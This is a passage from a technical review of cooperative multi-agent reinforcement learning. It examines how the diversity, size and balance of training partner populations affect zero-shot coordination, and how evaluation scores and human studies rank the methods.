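The spread of subtasks is the logarithm of a volume, much like the determinant in population diversity. The search's lead of 1.73 over HSP means about 40% more variance in each of the five main directions in which the partners' event counts differ. Yet the cooperator trained with the search's population scored less than half as much as the one trained with HSP's. Across the five populations, the rank correlation with the score with new partners was −0.4 for the spread of subtasks and 0.3 for the spread of skill.

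### Swapping the partner halfway

The remaining column comes from a test of whether a cooperator has learned to tell its training partners apart. The cooperator plays the first half of a game with partner i and the second half with partner j. If Jᵢⱼ is the return of that game and Jᵢᵢ the return of a full game with partner i, the drop is

Δᵢⱼ = Jᵢᵢ − Jᵢⱼ,

averaged over all pairs of partners. A cooperator that works out who its partner is, and remembers, will carry the wrong idea into the second half and do worse. One that plays the same way with everyone should lose nothing on average. Differences in skill between partners cancel out, because every partner plays as many first halves as second halves.

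The rank correlation between this drop and the score with new partners was 0.7. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population is more useful if it helps the cooperator learn to model its partners than if it is merely diverse. They suggest training the cooperator directly to model its partners, especially when the population is very diverse.

However, a cooperator that notices the swap and adjusts within a few steps would also lose very little in this test, so a large drop may indicate slow adjustment. In the TALENTS experiments, such a drop counted as a failure.

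The kitchen also keeps its state when the partner changes. An incoming partner may get stuck because plates are on counters where it never leaves them, which would lower the score even if the cooperator had no memory. But the score of −8.55 means that teams did better after a swap, and a cooperator ignoring its partner wouldn't be enough to explain that. Perhaps one partner filled the pots in the first half and the next one served the soup, which would be more likely in a population of specialists.

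### Five populations are too few

With only five populations, a rank correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orderings, 28 give a correlation at least that far from zero, so two unrelated rankings would do so about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23). For the correlation of −0.4, p is about 0.52.

The population from the quality-diversity search also has a large influence on all three correlations. Without it, the correlation for the spread of subtasks changes from −0.4 to 0.2, for the spread of skill from 0.3 to −0.4, and for the swap test from 0.7 to 0.4. Interpreting the correlations therefore depends on why this population trained such a poor cooperator, and diversity is only one of several ways in which it differs from the others.

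The members of this population varied little in skill. The other four populations had a spread of returns between 14 and 17, largely because they included copies from earlier in training. Strouse and colleagues' cooperator did much worse without such copies, so their absence could explain much of this population's poor result.

The search also changed only the last layer of a single pretrained network, so its partners all processed what they observed in the kitchen in the same way and started from the habits of one agent. They may have fetched very different numbers of onions while walking the same routes and using the same counters.

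Training time may also have mattered. Every cooperator trained for 50 million steps, half as many as Wang and colleagues used for populations of this size. A population with many unusual partners probably takes longer to learn from, so a cooperator trained with one may not have finished learning.

HSP's first place is easier to explain, since half of its training partners learned from the same kind of event rewards as the test partners. HSP had the second-widest spread of subtasks, but that may have helped only because its training partners varied in the same way as the test partners.

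The experiment still shows that a designer can widen the spread of subtasks considerably and end up with a worse cooperator, though the extra diversity may not be the cause.

### Adding distinct partners within a fixed budget

Teiletche and colleagues controlled the amount of training more tightly. They gave every Overcooked cooperator the same training budget and a pool of eight partners, but varied how many of the eight were distinct. A pool with one distinct partner held eight copies of it, and a pool with four held two copies of each. They repeated the experiment five times for each number of distinct partners, generating new partners every time.

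Every cooperator trained with only one or two distinct partners failed almost completely with at least one of the four held-out partners. With three or more, the score with the worst partner was much higher, averaging up to 39. The average score over all four held-out partners rose by 34% when the fourth distinct partner was added to the pool, and then levelled off.

This is good evidence that a cooperator needs more than one or two kinds of partner in this kitchen. The plateau makes sense because making soup involves only a handful of jobs. The held-out partners differed in which of these jobs they did, so a few specialists would cover most of what the test required. A test with more kinds of partner might have shown gains beyond four.

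Teiletche and colleagues also report that the diversity of the descriptions rose from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four and then levelled off, and that more diverse pools gave higher scores. They take the levelling off as a sign that the first few behaviours already cover most of the game. But if their figure counts the copies in the pool, as the value of 0 for a single partner suggests, much of this curve is arithmetic. Suppose all distinct partners are equally far apart. The share of pairs in the pool that differ is then:

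| Distinct partners among eight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ | 0% | 57% | 75% | 86% | 93% | 100% |

The diversity score would level off after four partners even if the fifth to eighth were as distinct as the first four. The experiment therefore shows that having several distinct partners helps, but not that a pool with more varied descriptions trains a better cooperator than another pool with the same number of distinct partners.

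How well the partners carry out the intended behaviours also seems to matter, since PopGen's programs trained better cooperators than reward-trained partners with the same descriptions did.

### Larger populations

Designers more often add partners without keeping the training budget fixed. Wang and colleagues trained most of their methods with populations of 12, 24 and 36, and COLE, which keeps adding new versions of the cooperator to its own population, with 25, 50 and 75. Scores generally rose with population size, but neither COLE nor Fictitious Co-Play gained from the last increase, and Wang and colleagues give the same reason for both. If each Fictitious Co-Play run supplies three copies, going from 24 to 36 partners adds only four new runs.

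Larger populations made little difference in the ordinary kitchens but had a clear benefit in those with several recipes, where the cooks could make up to five kinds of soup with different cooking times and rewards. This fits the view that a new partner is useful if it requires a new response, because several recipes give partners more ways to require one.

Training time complicates these comparisons. The cooperators trained for 50 million steps with 12 partners, 80 million with 24, and 100 million with 36. Those with more partners therefore had more practice overall but less with each partner, which fell from about 4.2 million steps to 3.3 million and then 2.8 million. The extra practice might explain some of the gains, and having less practice with each partner might explain why some methods stopped improving.

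*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) found an actual decline in five-player Hanabi. The paper introduces ScaPT, a method that stores all the partners in one network, with a small separate module for each, and it uses the same design for TrajeDi and MEP. Paired with self-play agents from other algorithms, the cooperators scored:

| Partners in training | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
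|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

All three methods did worse with 15 partners than with eight, though the differences are not much larger than the reported uncertainties, which are mostly between 1 and 2 points. Every model trained for 500 epochs whatever its population size, so a cooperator with 15 partners probably had about half as much practice with each as one with eight. The partners also had to share more of one network. Either of these factors could have caused the decline even if diversity itself does no harm.

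The same paper contains a cleaner test in two-player Hanabi that varied only the weight on the diversity bonus. Without the bonus, the partners soon chose the same actions almost all the time, and the cooperator did well in training but poorly with strangers. A moderate bonus kept the partners different and improved the scores with strangers. A bonus ten times larger made the partners no more diverse and lowered their self-play scores. This supports a moderate amount of diversity, though the baseline was unusually uniform. Partners with separate networks would probably have differed somewhat even without a bonus, as independent self-play agents in Hanabi do.

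Ni and colleagues saw gains in Counter Circuit over a much wider range, up to 75 partners. Each partner trained with its own randomly altered reward, so extra partners were more likely to behave in new ways than extra self-play runs would be.

### Skilled partners

Adding training partners may not help if they are all of the wrong kind. Wang and colleagues split their held-out partners at the median self-play score and compared how close the cooperators came to the return of an approximate best response. All the methods did worse with the more skilled half, and enlarging the training population helped less with that half.

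Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods don't produce enough varied experts. In Fictitious Co-Play, for example, two thirds of the partners are copies saved before training finished. Training with these copies teaches the cooperator to help weak partners, which is useful, but weak partners often have no firm convention for it to learn.

Cooperators could also fall further short with experts because there is more reward to lose, even if they had trained with plenty of experts. Even the best response to a weak partner may earn only a few soups, and a cooperator that does most of the work itself can get close to that. The best response to an expert earns far more, and any hesitation or blocked corridor loses part of it. A designer could test whether training with more experts narrows the gap by replacing some weak partners with varied experts and keeping the population the same size.

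In the benchmark's football task, a short attacking scenario, training with a population made a large difference, but how the population was made diverse hardly mattered. Self-play agents reached 20% of the approximate best response's return, and E3T, which trains with a noisy copy of the cooperator, reached 66%. The five methods with populations reached between 75% and 81%, with overlapping confidence intervals. One of them, Fictitious Co-Play, reached 78% without a diversity objective.

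### Games where diversity made no difference

McKee and colleagues tested population size by training populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents in four quite different games, and populations of 16 in one of them, Capture the Flag. That game sets two teams of two against each other. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. The fourth game is a version of Overcooked with tomato soup.

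Expected action variation, their measure of how differently agents act in the same state, rose with population size in all four games. Performance did not always follow:

| Game | Effect of a larger population on performance |
|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | None detected (F = 0.06, p = 1.0) |
| Traffic Navigation | None detected (F = 0.22, p = 1.0) |
| Overcooked | Higher reward (F = 5.2, p = 0.008) |
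| Capture the Flag | Stronger teams |

F compares the differences in results between population sizes with the variation between repeated runs. Values far below 1 mean that results differed less between population sizes than chance would usually produce. With five runs per size, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

In Overcooked and Capture the Flag, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to two, that is, from self-play to having any other partner. Each later addition helped less, much as in Teiletche and colleagues' kitchen environment.

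The paper doesn't establish why the other two games showed no benefit. In traffic, an agent that keeps its distance may do well whatever conventions the other drivers follow. In HarvestPatch, a player's reward depends on how many apples the others leave, but the player may not need to pick differently for each of them. If so, agents would learn little from training with varied partners in either game.

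These populations also differ from those in the usual two-stage method. Their members trained with one another and kept learning, so they could develop shared habits, and each agent was both a partner and a cooperator. The results show what happens when agents train together in larger groups, so they are only indirect evidence about training one cooperator with frozen partners.

McKee and colleagues also varied the number of game levels used in training, from 1 to 10,000. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones in all four games, and the gap in performance between familiar and new levels almost disappeared at about 1,000 training levels. But they ran the population experiments on one level at a time, so they could not test whether varied partners still help when the levels also vary. Later foraging results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that they do.

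### When a random partner is enough

In Overcooked experiments, varied partners also create varied situations. A diverse population might therefore help the same way the unfamiliar starting situations used by Gessler and colleagues did, even if the cooperator never learns a second convention.

Their Button Game shows an extreme case. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. There are twice as many bulbs as buttons, and each press lights one bulb. The bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. He can guess correctly without any prior agreement with Alice, yet Bobs trained in self-play failed with new Alices because they had only learned about the few bulbs their own partners lit. A Bob trained with a single Alice who pressed buttons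 at random scored perfectly with all the new Alices.

Random partners would be useless for training in Ni and colleagues' similar-looking signalling game, because the signal means something only if Alice uses it consistently. With a random Alice, a guess is right one time in four and loses half a point on average, so Bob's best response is never to guess. A Bob trained this way would score 0 out of 16 with every Alice. He needs the diversity that comes from practising with partners who have different conventions and follow them consistently.

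An entropy bonus can therefore look very effective in one game and worthless in another. If Overcooked mostly resembles the Button Game, as Gessler and colleagues' results suggest for some kitchens, almost any source of new situations will raise the score there. Such a gain would not show that every kind of diversity also prepares a cooperator for clashing conventions.

### Separating diversity from skill and ease of learning

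Some kinds of diversity have helped train better cooperators in some tasks. Strouse and colleagues showed that partners with a range of skill clearly helped in Overcooked. Partners that did different jobs helped in a kitchen where the work can be divided. Partners with conflicting conventions helped most in small games where mismatched choices earn nothing, such as Rahman and colleagues' Cooperative Reaching. No experiment so far has shown that a wider spread of actions or event counts helps when the partners' skill and the cooperator's practice are held constant.

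A better experiment would start from a large pool of partners whose approximate best responses are already known, such as the 176 candidates that Wang and colleagues trained in Coordination Ring. Researchers could then draw many populations of the same size from this pool, some with high diversity and some with low, while matching the distribution of returns that partners earn with their best responses. Adding copies of the partners from earlier in training to half the populations of each kind would show the separate effect of a range of skill.

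One can check how easily a cooperator learns from each population by training it until its scores stop improving and then measuring how well it does with its training partners. A poor score means that it has not learned to work with them. A good score with them but a poor one with unfamiliar partners suggests that the population lacked something. In Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked results, CoMeDi's cooperator averaged 313 with its training partners but only 86 with the held-out ones, while PopGen's averaged 212 and 121. CoMeDi's main problem there was evidently not a failure to learn from its partners.

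The held-out partners would have to come from several sources, so that no training population has an advantage because it was made the same way as the test partners. The experiment would also need many more than five populations. A rank correlation of 0.7 reaches the usual 5% significance level with about nine populations, while one of 0.4 needs about 25.

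## How an unbalanced set of partners distorts a score

Drawing held-out partners from several sources keeps a test from favouring one training method, but the score also depends on how many partners of each kind the test includes. Suppose eight of ten test partners go to landmark A and two go to B. An agent that always goes to A scores 0.8. Another agent reaches its partner's landmark 70% of the time, whichever partner it has, so it scores 0.7. With five partners of each kind, the first agent scores 0.5 and the second still scores 0.7, so the ranking reverses.

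The score of the agent that always goes to A equals the share of test partners that go there, so the agent wins whenever that share is above 70%. Test designers usually get their partners from a training process rather than choosing such shares deliberately, and that process may produce some behaviours far more often than others. In the Stag Hunt with separate payoffs, for example, a test set of independent self-play agents would consist almost entirely of hare hunters.

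### Choosing test partners

Wang and colleagues designed the selection procedure in ZSC-Eval to reduce this problem. Their candidates learn from randomly drawn event rewards, and many different rewards lead to much the same behaviour, so the pool of candidates is itself unbalanced. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train up to 194 candidates, each alongside an approximate best response.
2. Count what each best response does in its games, such as fetching onions or delivering soups.
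3. Pick a subset of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible, as measured by BR-Div.
4. Add earlier copies of the chosen partners, saved when they earned about half as much with their best responses.
5. Train an approximate best response for every partner in the final set.

The third step draws these subsets at random, with probability proportional to their determinants. This technique is called a *determinantal point process*. The ten partners above form 45 possible pairs, and only 16 of them contain one partner of each kind, so an ordinary random draw gives a balanced pair 36% of the time. The determinant is 1 for those 16 pairs and 0 for the other 29, so the determinantal process always draws a balanced pair. If the best responses to two partners are nearly identical, the determinant is close to 0 and the process seldom draws them together.

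The fourth step adds variety in skill, but the number of earlier copies also affects the score. Wang and colleagues test with 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in two. If every chosen partner contributes one earlier copy, half the test partners are only half-skilled. All the training methods came closer to the best response with the less skilled half, so a test with fewer earlier copies would probably give every method a lower score.

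Researchers still use this selection procedure. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, applied it to cooking games where each cook sees only the area nearby. They chose 12 partners from 24 candidates in one game and 12 from 60 in another. Before computing the determinant, they divided each event count by the highest count for that event in the pool, so that very frequent events would not dominate the choice. They maximised the logarithm of the determinant, which selects the same subset as maximising the determinant.

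Selection is limited by the available candidates. If 18 of the 24 candidates needed the same response, at least six of the 12 chosen partners would need it too. The pool of 60 leaves more room to correct an imbalance.

Yang and colleagues also had every agent play five games with each partner from each of the two starting positions. This removes another possible imbalance, since one position may be easier than the other. However, they report average rewards, which give some partners more influence than others even when every partner plays the same number of games.

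### What each partner makes possible

Partners differ in how much a team can earn with them. Suppose the best possible return is 200 with a skilled partner and 40 with a weak one, and two agents score as follows:

| | With the skilled partner | With the weak partner | Average return | Mean share of the best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | 200 | 40 | 120 | 1 |
| **First agent** | 150 | 40 | 95 | 0.875 |
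| **Second agent** | 180 | 10 | 95 | 0.575 |

The two agents have the same average return. But with the weak partner, the first agent does as well as anyone could, while the second gets only a quarter of the possible points. This difference hardly shows in the average because the skilled partner accounts for 200 of the 240 available points, or 83%.

The last column is a simple version of *BR-Prox*, the score that Wang and colleagues propose. For an agent π and test partners πᵢ, it is

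BR-Prox(π) = aggregate over i of [ J(π, πᵢ) / J(BR′(πᵢ), πᵢ) ],

where BR′(πᵢ) is the approximate best response that training found for partner i. The aggregate can be a mean, a median or another kind of average.

Dividing by the best return gives both partners equal influence, but it makes each soup count for more with the weak partner. Losing one 20-point soup lowers the mean by 0.05 with the skilled partner and by 0.25 with the weak one. This suits a designer who wants the agent to help every partner about as well as possible. The average return is better for a designer who only wants the kitchen to serve as many soups as possible. Random variation in the weak partner's games also affects the score five times as much, so those games need more repetitions.

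The two scores can agree. In Wang and colleagues' football task, goals scored and BR-Prox ranked the seven training methods in almost the same order. The choice of score matters most when some partners allow much higher scores than others and the agents being compared do well with different partners.

### Weak best responses and discarded failures

BR-Prox is only as reliable as the best responses in its denominator. For example, if two other agents play with the same partners, and one scores 180 and 20 while the other scores 120 and 30, their mean ratios are 0.70 and 0.675, so the first ranks slightly higher. If training produces a poor response to the weak partner, earning 20 when 40 is possible, both agents' ratios with that partner double. The means become 0.95 and 1.05, and the second agent ranks higher. Its score is also above 1, which would be impossible with true best responses.

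A weak best response therefore inflates every score and gives the partner concerned more influence. This is most likely with partners who are hard to learn from. A ratio above 1 shows that the response is too weak, but a response can be too weak even if no tested agent beats it. Taking the highest score from several trained responses, as *JaxAHT* does, reduces the problem. Including every agent ever tested would reduce it further, but then each new agent that set a record would change the scores of all the others.

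The method of averaging can also distort the score. Wang and colleagues use the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes the score less sensitive to a few extreme results, but with 20 partners it can discard the five with whom the agent does worst. Suppose one agent gets a ratio of 0.8 with all 20 partners, and another gets 0.8 with 15 of them and 0 with the other five. Their plain means are 0.8 and 0.6, but both have an interquartile mean of 0.8.

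In the opening example, the interquartile mean makes the distortion worse. The agent that always goes to A has ratios of 1 with eight partners and 0 with two. The interquartile mean drops both zeros and gives this agent a score of 1, well above the more adaptable agent's 0.7. With five partners of each kind, the first agent scores 0.5 and the more adaptable one 0.7. The interquartile mean is therefore safe only if the partners were selected so that no important kind is rare.

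Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting confidence intervals and the range of the middle half of the scores. That range shows more of the variation but still leaves out the lowest-scoring partners. Listing the score for each partner, or at least the lowest few, would show whether an agent fails completely with any of them.

### Unbalanced training populations

The same imbalance can lead a cooperator to neglect rare partners. If eight of ten training partners go to A, a cooperator that already goes there can gain at most 0.2 by learning to follow its partner, and only a fifth of its practice is with the partners it could learn this from.

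Zhao and colleagues argue that sampling partners equally can also lead a cooperator to neglect the difficult ones. It earns higher returns with easy partners, so it may maximise its average return by exploiting them. To counter this, MEP samples a partner more often if the cooperator's return with it is low. In the simplest rule, the probability of sampling a partner is proportional to one over that return. With three partners and returns of 200, 100 and 40, the probabilities are 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%.

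For stability, MEP uses ranks instead of the returns themselves. With n partners, the one with the lowest return gets rank n and the one with the highest gets rank 1, and

p(πᵢ) = rankᵢ^β / (rank₁^β + … + rankₙ^β).

When β = 0, the cooperator is equally likely to train with any partner. As β grows, it trains more often with the partner that gives it the lowest return, which amounts to maximising that return instead of the average.

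Suppose the cooperator always goes to A. The two partners at B then have ranks 9 and 10, and with β = 1 their combined share of the practice is 35%, up from 20% under equal sampling. That may help a cooperator that can see its partner, but one that can't will still do best by going to A, because the partners there still make up most of its games. With β = 3, the share of the partners at B rises to 57%, and going to B becomes the better choice. But ranking partners one by one doesn't correct for the number of copies, so once the cooperator switches, the eight partners at A have the low returns and take up over 99% of the games, which pushes it back to A.

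Zhao and colleagues, whose populations normally had five members, found that removing prioritised sampling lowered the cooperator's scores when it was paired with a model of human play. Wang and colleagues noticed that larger populations need a smaller β, and used 0.5. With 36 partners, the hardest partner is six times as likely to be sampled as the easiest when β is 0.5, and 46,656 times as likely when β is 3.

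A low return can also mean that the partner is weak, in which case extra practice is wasted. The agent in the earlier example scores 150 out of a possible 200 with the skilled partner and 40 out of a possible 40 with the weak one. Under MEP, it would practise mainly with the weak partner, even though it can improve only with the skilled one.

### Training for the worst mix of partners

Instead of fixing a rule for sampling, one can look for a policy that does as well as possible under the least favourable mix of partners. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, treat this as a game between the cooperator and an imaginary opponent who chooses how often each training partner appears. If w is the list of these shares, the cooperator solves

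max over π of min over w of [ w₁J(π, π₁) + … + w_K J(π, π_K) ].

A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst partner. The solution therefore has the highest possible worst-case return, and its average return is at least that high for any mix of the training partners. Extra copies of a partner don't change the solution, because they don't change the lowest return. If the cooperator must choose between A and B without seeing its partner, the solution is to go to each half the time, however many partners go to A.

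In practice, the algorithm adjusts the policy and the mix of partners in small steps. The policy learns to do better with the current mix, and the mix shifts towards the partners with whom the policy does badly. If nobody can score with a particular partner, the opponent could choose that partner every time. Villin and colleagues therefore also try a version based on regret, which measures how far the policy's return falls short of the best response's and is zero for such a partner.

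The agent with the best worst-case return may not have the lowest worst-case regret. With the skilled and weak partners above, the agent that scores 150 and 40 has the better worst-case return, 40 against 10. But it also has the larger worst-case regret, because it falls 50 points short of the best achievable return with the skilled partner, while the other agent never falls more than 30 points short. Villin and colleagues suggest using worst-case return where results must not fall below some level, as in surgery, and regret where the aim is to stay close to the best achievable return.

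They compared both versions against equal sampling in two settings. The first was a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents trained with nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The second was a cooking game like Overcooked, with ten training partners and a separately trained set of test partners.

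| Sampling of partners | Dilemma, training partners: average | Lowest return | Largest regret | Cooking, new partners: average | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Worst mix by return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Worst mix by regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 172 | 65 | 248 |

In the dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, each sampling method did best on the measure it was designed for. But under the method based on the lowest return, the opponent chose only the worst partner, which always defects, so the agent never learned how to respond to a partner that cooperates. This agent's largest regret was almost twice that of the agent trained with equal sampling.

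In the cooking game, training for the worst mix also gave higher averages, even with the training partners themselves (267 for the return-based version and 210 for equal sampling). Equal sampling directly maximises that average, so no policy could beat a cooperator fully trained that way. The one in the experiment had evidently not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix works as a curriculum and speeds up learning. That is useful, but it means the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a better balance of partners. With three runs per method, the size of the gain is also uncertain.

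The worst-case guarantee extends to new partners only if each behaves almost exactly like some training partner. Even then, as Villin and colleagues note, the average score can still fall to the worst-case level, since all the new partners might resemble the training partner with whom the agent does worst.

### Scores that duplicates cannot change

A test designer could also leave the duplicates in the test and use a score that they don't affect. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem using three agents that behave like rock, paper and scissors, where each beats one of the others about 99% of the time and loses to the other just as often. Each agent's score is its average log-odds of winning, which is 0 for all three. Adding a second copy of paper raises the score of scissors to 1.15 and lowers that of rock to −1.15, although neither has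 become stronger or weaker.

*Nash averaging*, a remedy for this distortion, also works for agents tested on a set of tasks. It uses a game between two players, in which one chooses a mix of agents to raise the score and the other chooses a mix of tasks to lower it. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither player can gain by changing its mix. Each agent's final score is its average over the tasks, weighted by the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible.

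Suppose the tasks in a test are partners, with eight at landmark A and two at landmark B, and an agent scores 1 if it goes to its partner's landmark and 0 otherwise. In a plain average, an agent that always goes to A scores 0.8 and one that always goes to B scores 0.2. The hardest mix of partners, which makes the better agent's score as low as possible, gives each landmark half the weight and splits that half among the partners there, so both agents score 0.5. Adding a copy of a partner would split its landmark's weight further but leave both scores unchanged.

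Duplicate partners can still affect the score through the rule for choosing among equilibria. If the agent that is right 70% of the time is included, it scores 0.7 with every mix, so all mixes that give the partners at A between 30% and 70% of the weight are equally hard. With one partner at each landmark, the most even mix is half and half, and the agent that always goes to A scores 0.5. With eight partners at A and two at B, the most even mix of the ten gives the partners at A 70% of the weight. The agent that always goes to A then scores 0.7, the same as the more adaptable agent. Balduzzi and colleagues state that redundant copies make no difference, but this example suggests that their result holds only if the hardest mix is unique apart from how copies share their weight.

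*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar difficulty with choosing equilibria by entropy, and avoids it by not choosing a single equilibrium. Its method also suits cooperation better because it isn't limited to games between two players with opposite interests. The method looks for the most stable joint plan, the one from which players lose most by switching to a fixed choice. A strategy's rating is the change in return for a player who switches to it.

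Suppose the player choosing the agent and the player choosing the partner both receive the team's return. The most stable plan then sends the agent and partner to A half the time and to B the other half, using the matching specialist each time, and earns 1. An agent's rating is what it would earn if it were always used, minus what the plan earns. The agent that goes to A would earn 0.5, so its rating is −0.5, and the adaptable agent would earn 0.7, so its rating is −0.3. Adding copies of a partner changes neither rating, but the ratings do depend on which other agents are in the test. Without the specialist for B, the two remaining agents would tie at −0.21.

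Nash averaging can lead to different conclusions from a plain average. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. Some programs beat the human on the plain average, but under Nash averaging the human tied with the best programs. The researchers suggest that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs of the time and too few that tested specifically human skills.

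Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that Nash averaging takes control of the weights away from the user, treats the tasks as adversarial, and can change its weights sharply after a small change in the data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the result may depend on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that users cannot mark some tasks as more important. In a test of cooperation, a natural way to give a common kind of partner more importance is to include more partners of that kind, but a score that ignores copies would ignore this too.

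### What counts as balanced

Real partners may be just as unevenly distributed as simulated ones. If 80% of the people an agent will meet go to A, the eight-to-two test was right about the average. A balanced test would underrate the agent that always goes to A, at least for someone who cares only about average results. Three different scores are possible, where s_k is the agent's score with partners of kind k and p_k is the share of real partners of that kind:

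- *expected score*: p₁s₁ + … + p_K s_K
- *equal-coverage score*: (s₁ + … + s_K)/K
- *worst-case score*: the lowest s_k.

For the two agents in the opening example, they are:

| Agent | Expected, if 80% go to A | Equal coverage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The expected score predicts the agent's average performance, but calculating it requires the shares p_k, which designers rarely know. It can also be high for an agent that is useless to a minority, such as people who cook only with tomatoes. The worst-case score is low for such an agent and doesn't require the shares, but one very unusual partner can determine it.

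Equal coverage shows how many kinds of partner an agent can handle, but the result depends on how the designer divides partners into kinds. If partners that reach A through the doorway and partners that reach it round the outside count as two kinds, A gets two thirds of the weight. Choosing partners by their best responses avoids this mistake, but someone still has to decide which events to count.

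The candidate partners in ZSC-Eval are meant to approximate those an agent will meet in use, but Wang and colleagues then select a subset for its diversity. If some kinds of partner are more common than others in use, this selection removes information about how common each kind is. The benchmark is therefore better suited to measuring how wide a range of partners an agent can work with than to predicting its average performance.

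When the shares are known, it also doesn't matter whether the agent maximises expected return or minimises expected regret, as Wang and colleagues show in *ROTATE*. The best possible return with each partner doesn't depend on the agent, so expected return and expected regret always add up to the same constant. When the shares are unknown, Wang and colleagues argue for minimising the worst-case regret with competent partners.

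A benchmark can leave this choice to its users by reporting a separate score for each kind of partner. A user who expects 60% of partners to go to A can then calculate that the agent that always goes to A will average 0.6, and choose the other agent.

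## Whether tests with simulated partners predict results with people

Nobody knows how many of an agent's future human partners will play in each way, so a designer has to hope that agents that do well with simulated partners will also do well with people. Wang and colleagues tested this for ZSC-Eval. They recruited 152 people through a university and got valid data from 145. Each person played 14 games, one with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens. The games came in random order and lasted 400 steps, or about a minute. Players could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats.

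### Five methods in two kitchens

The published table ranks five of the methods by their results with people and with three kinds of simulated partner: partners that ZSC-Eval selects for their varied best responses, imitations trained on recorded human games, and self-play agents. The last column gives the rank correlation with the human results, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical.

| Kitchen | Partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
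|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | Selected partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Imitations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | Selected partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Imitations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

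Wang and colleagues conclude that their selected partners give results close to those with people, but five ranks are too few to establish much. If two rankings of five methods were unrelated, their correlation would be at least as far from zero as 0.90 about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08), and at least as far as 0.60 about 35% of the time (p ≈ 0.35). Only a perfect match would be significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.02).

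Some of the ranking is also easy to get right. Self-play came last with every kind of partner. A test that ranked self-play last and put the other four methods in random order would still have an average correlation of 0.5 with the human results. COLE came fourth with people, and also with both the selected partners and the imitations. With those two places fixed, the correlation can't fall below 0.60. The imitations had this minimum correlation in Counter Circuit because they reversed the order of the top three.

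In Coordination Ring, the selected partners and the imitations produced the same ranking, so the results from this kitchen don't show which is the better test. The case for the selected partners therefore depends on the order of three methods in Counter Circuit, which a random guess would get right one time in six. The selected partners may also favour HSP because they resemble its training partners. HSP ranked one place higher with them than with people in Coordination Ring, and a bias of this kind would have helped it to rank first in Counter Circuit.

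The evidence against self-play agents as test partners is a little stronger, because tests with them gave rankings that were wrong in the same direction in both kitchens. COLE ranked two or three places too high and HSP one or three places too low. A designer who relied on these tests in Counter Circuit would have chosen COLE, which came fourth out of five with people.

Imitations of people may be unreliable because they learn from so few games. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on five recorded games per kitchen, and on only three in Forced Coordination, which is too few to learn much about how people differ.

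### Which methods come first with people

Most other studies with people check whether a new method beats older ones. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues found that their Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher with people than an agent trained with a model of human play, and that people preferred it. In 2023, CoMeDi, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, scored highest in its own study. Both methods had also done well with simulated partners.

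*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* tested four methods with 12 people, who each played with every agent once in each of three kitchens, for 144 games in total. It also tested the methods with artificial partners, which were BRDiv agents, planning programs, scripted specialists, and agents that moved at random or stood still. With these partners, UPD averaged 94 points over five kitchens, compared with 77 for E3T, 68 for MEP and 40 for self-play. UPD also scored significantly higher than the other three with people. But the paper reports that MEP and E3T ranked differently with people than with artificial partners, and warns that tests between agents may not predict results with people.

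One possible reason is that E3T trains with a partner that moves at random half the time. This prepares it for a test that includes random agents, but few people play that way. Chance may also explain the change, since there were only 12 players. Yan and colleagues' own study with 20 people had favoured E3T. If studies with people produce different rankings of two methods, no simulated test can match all of them.

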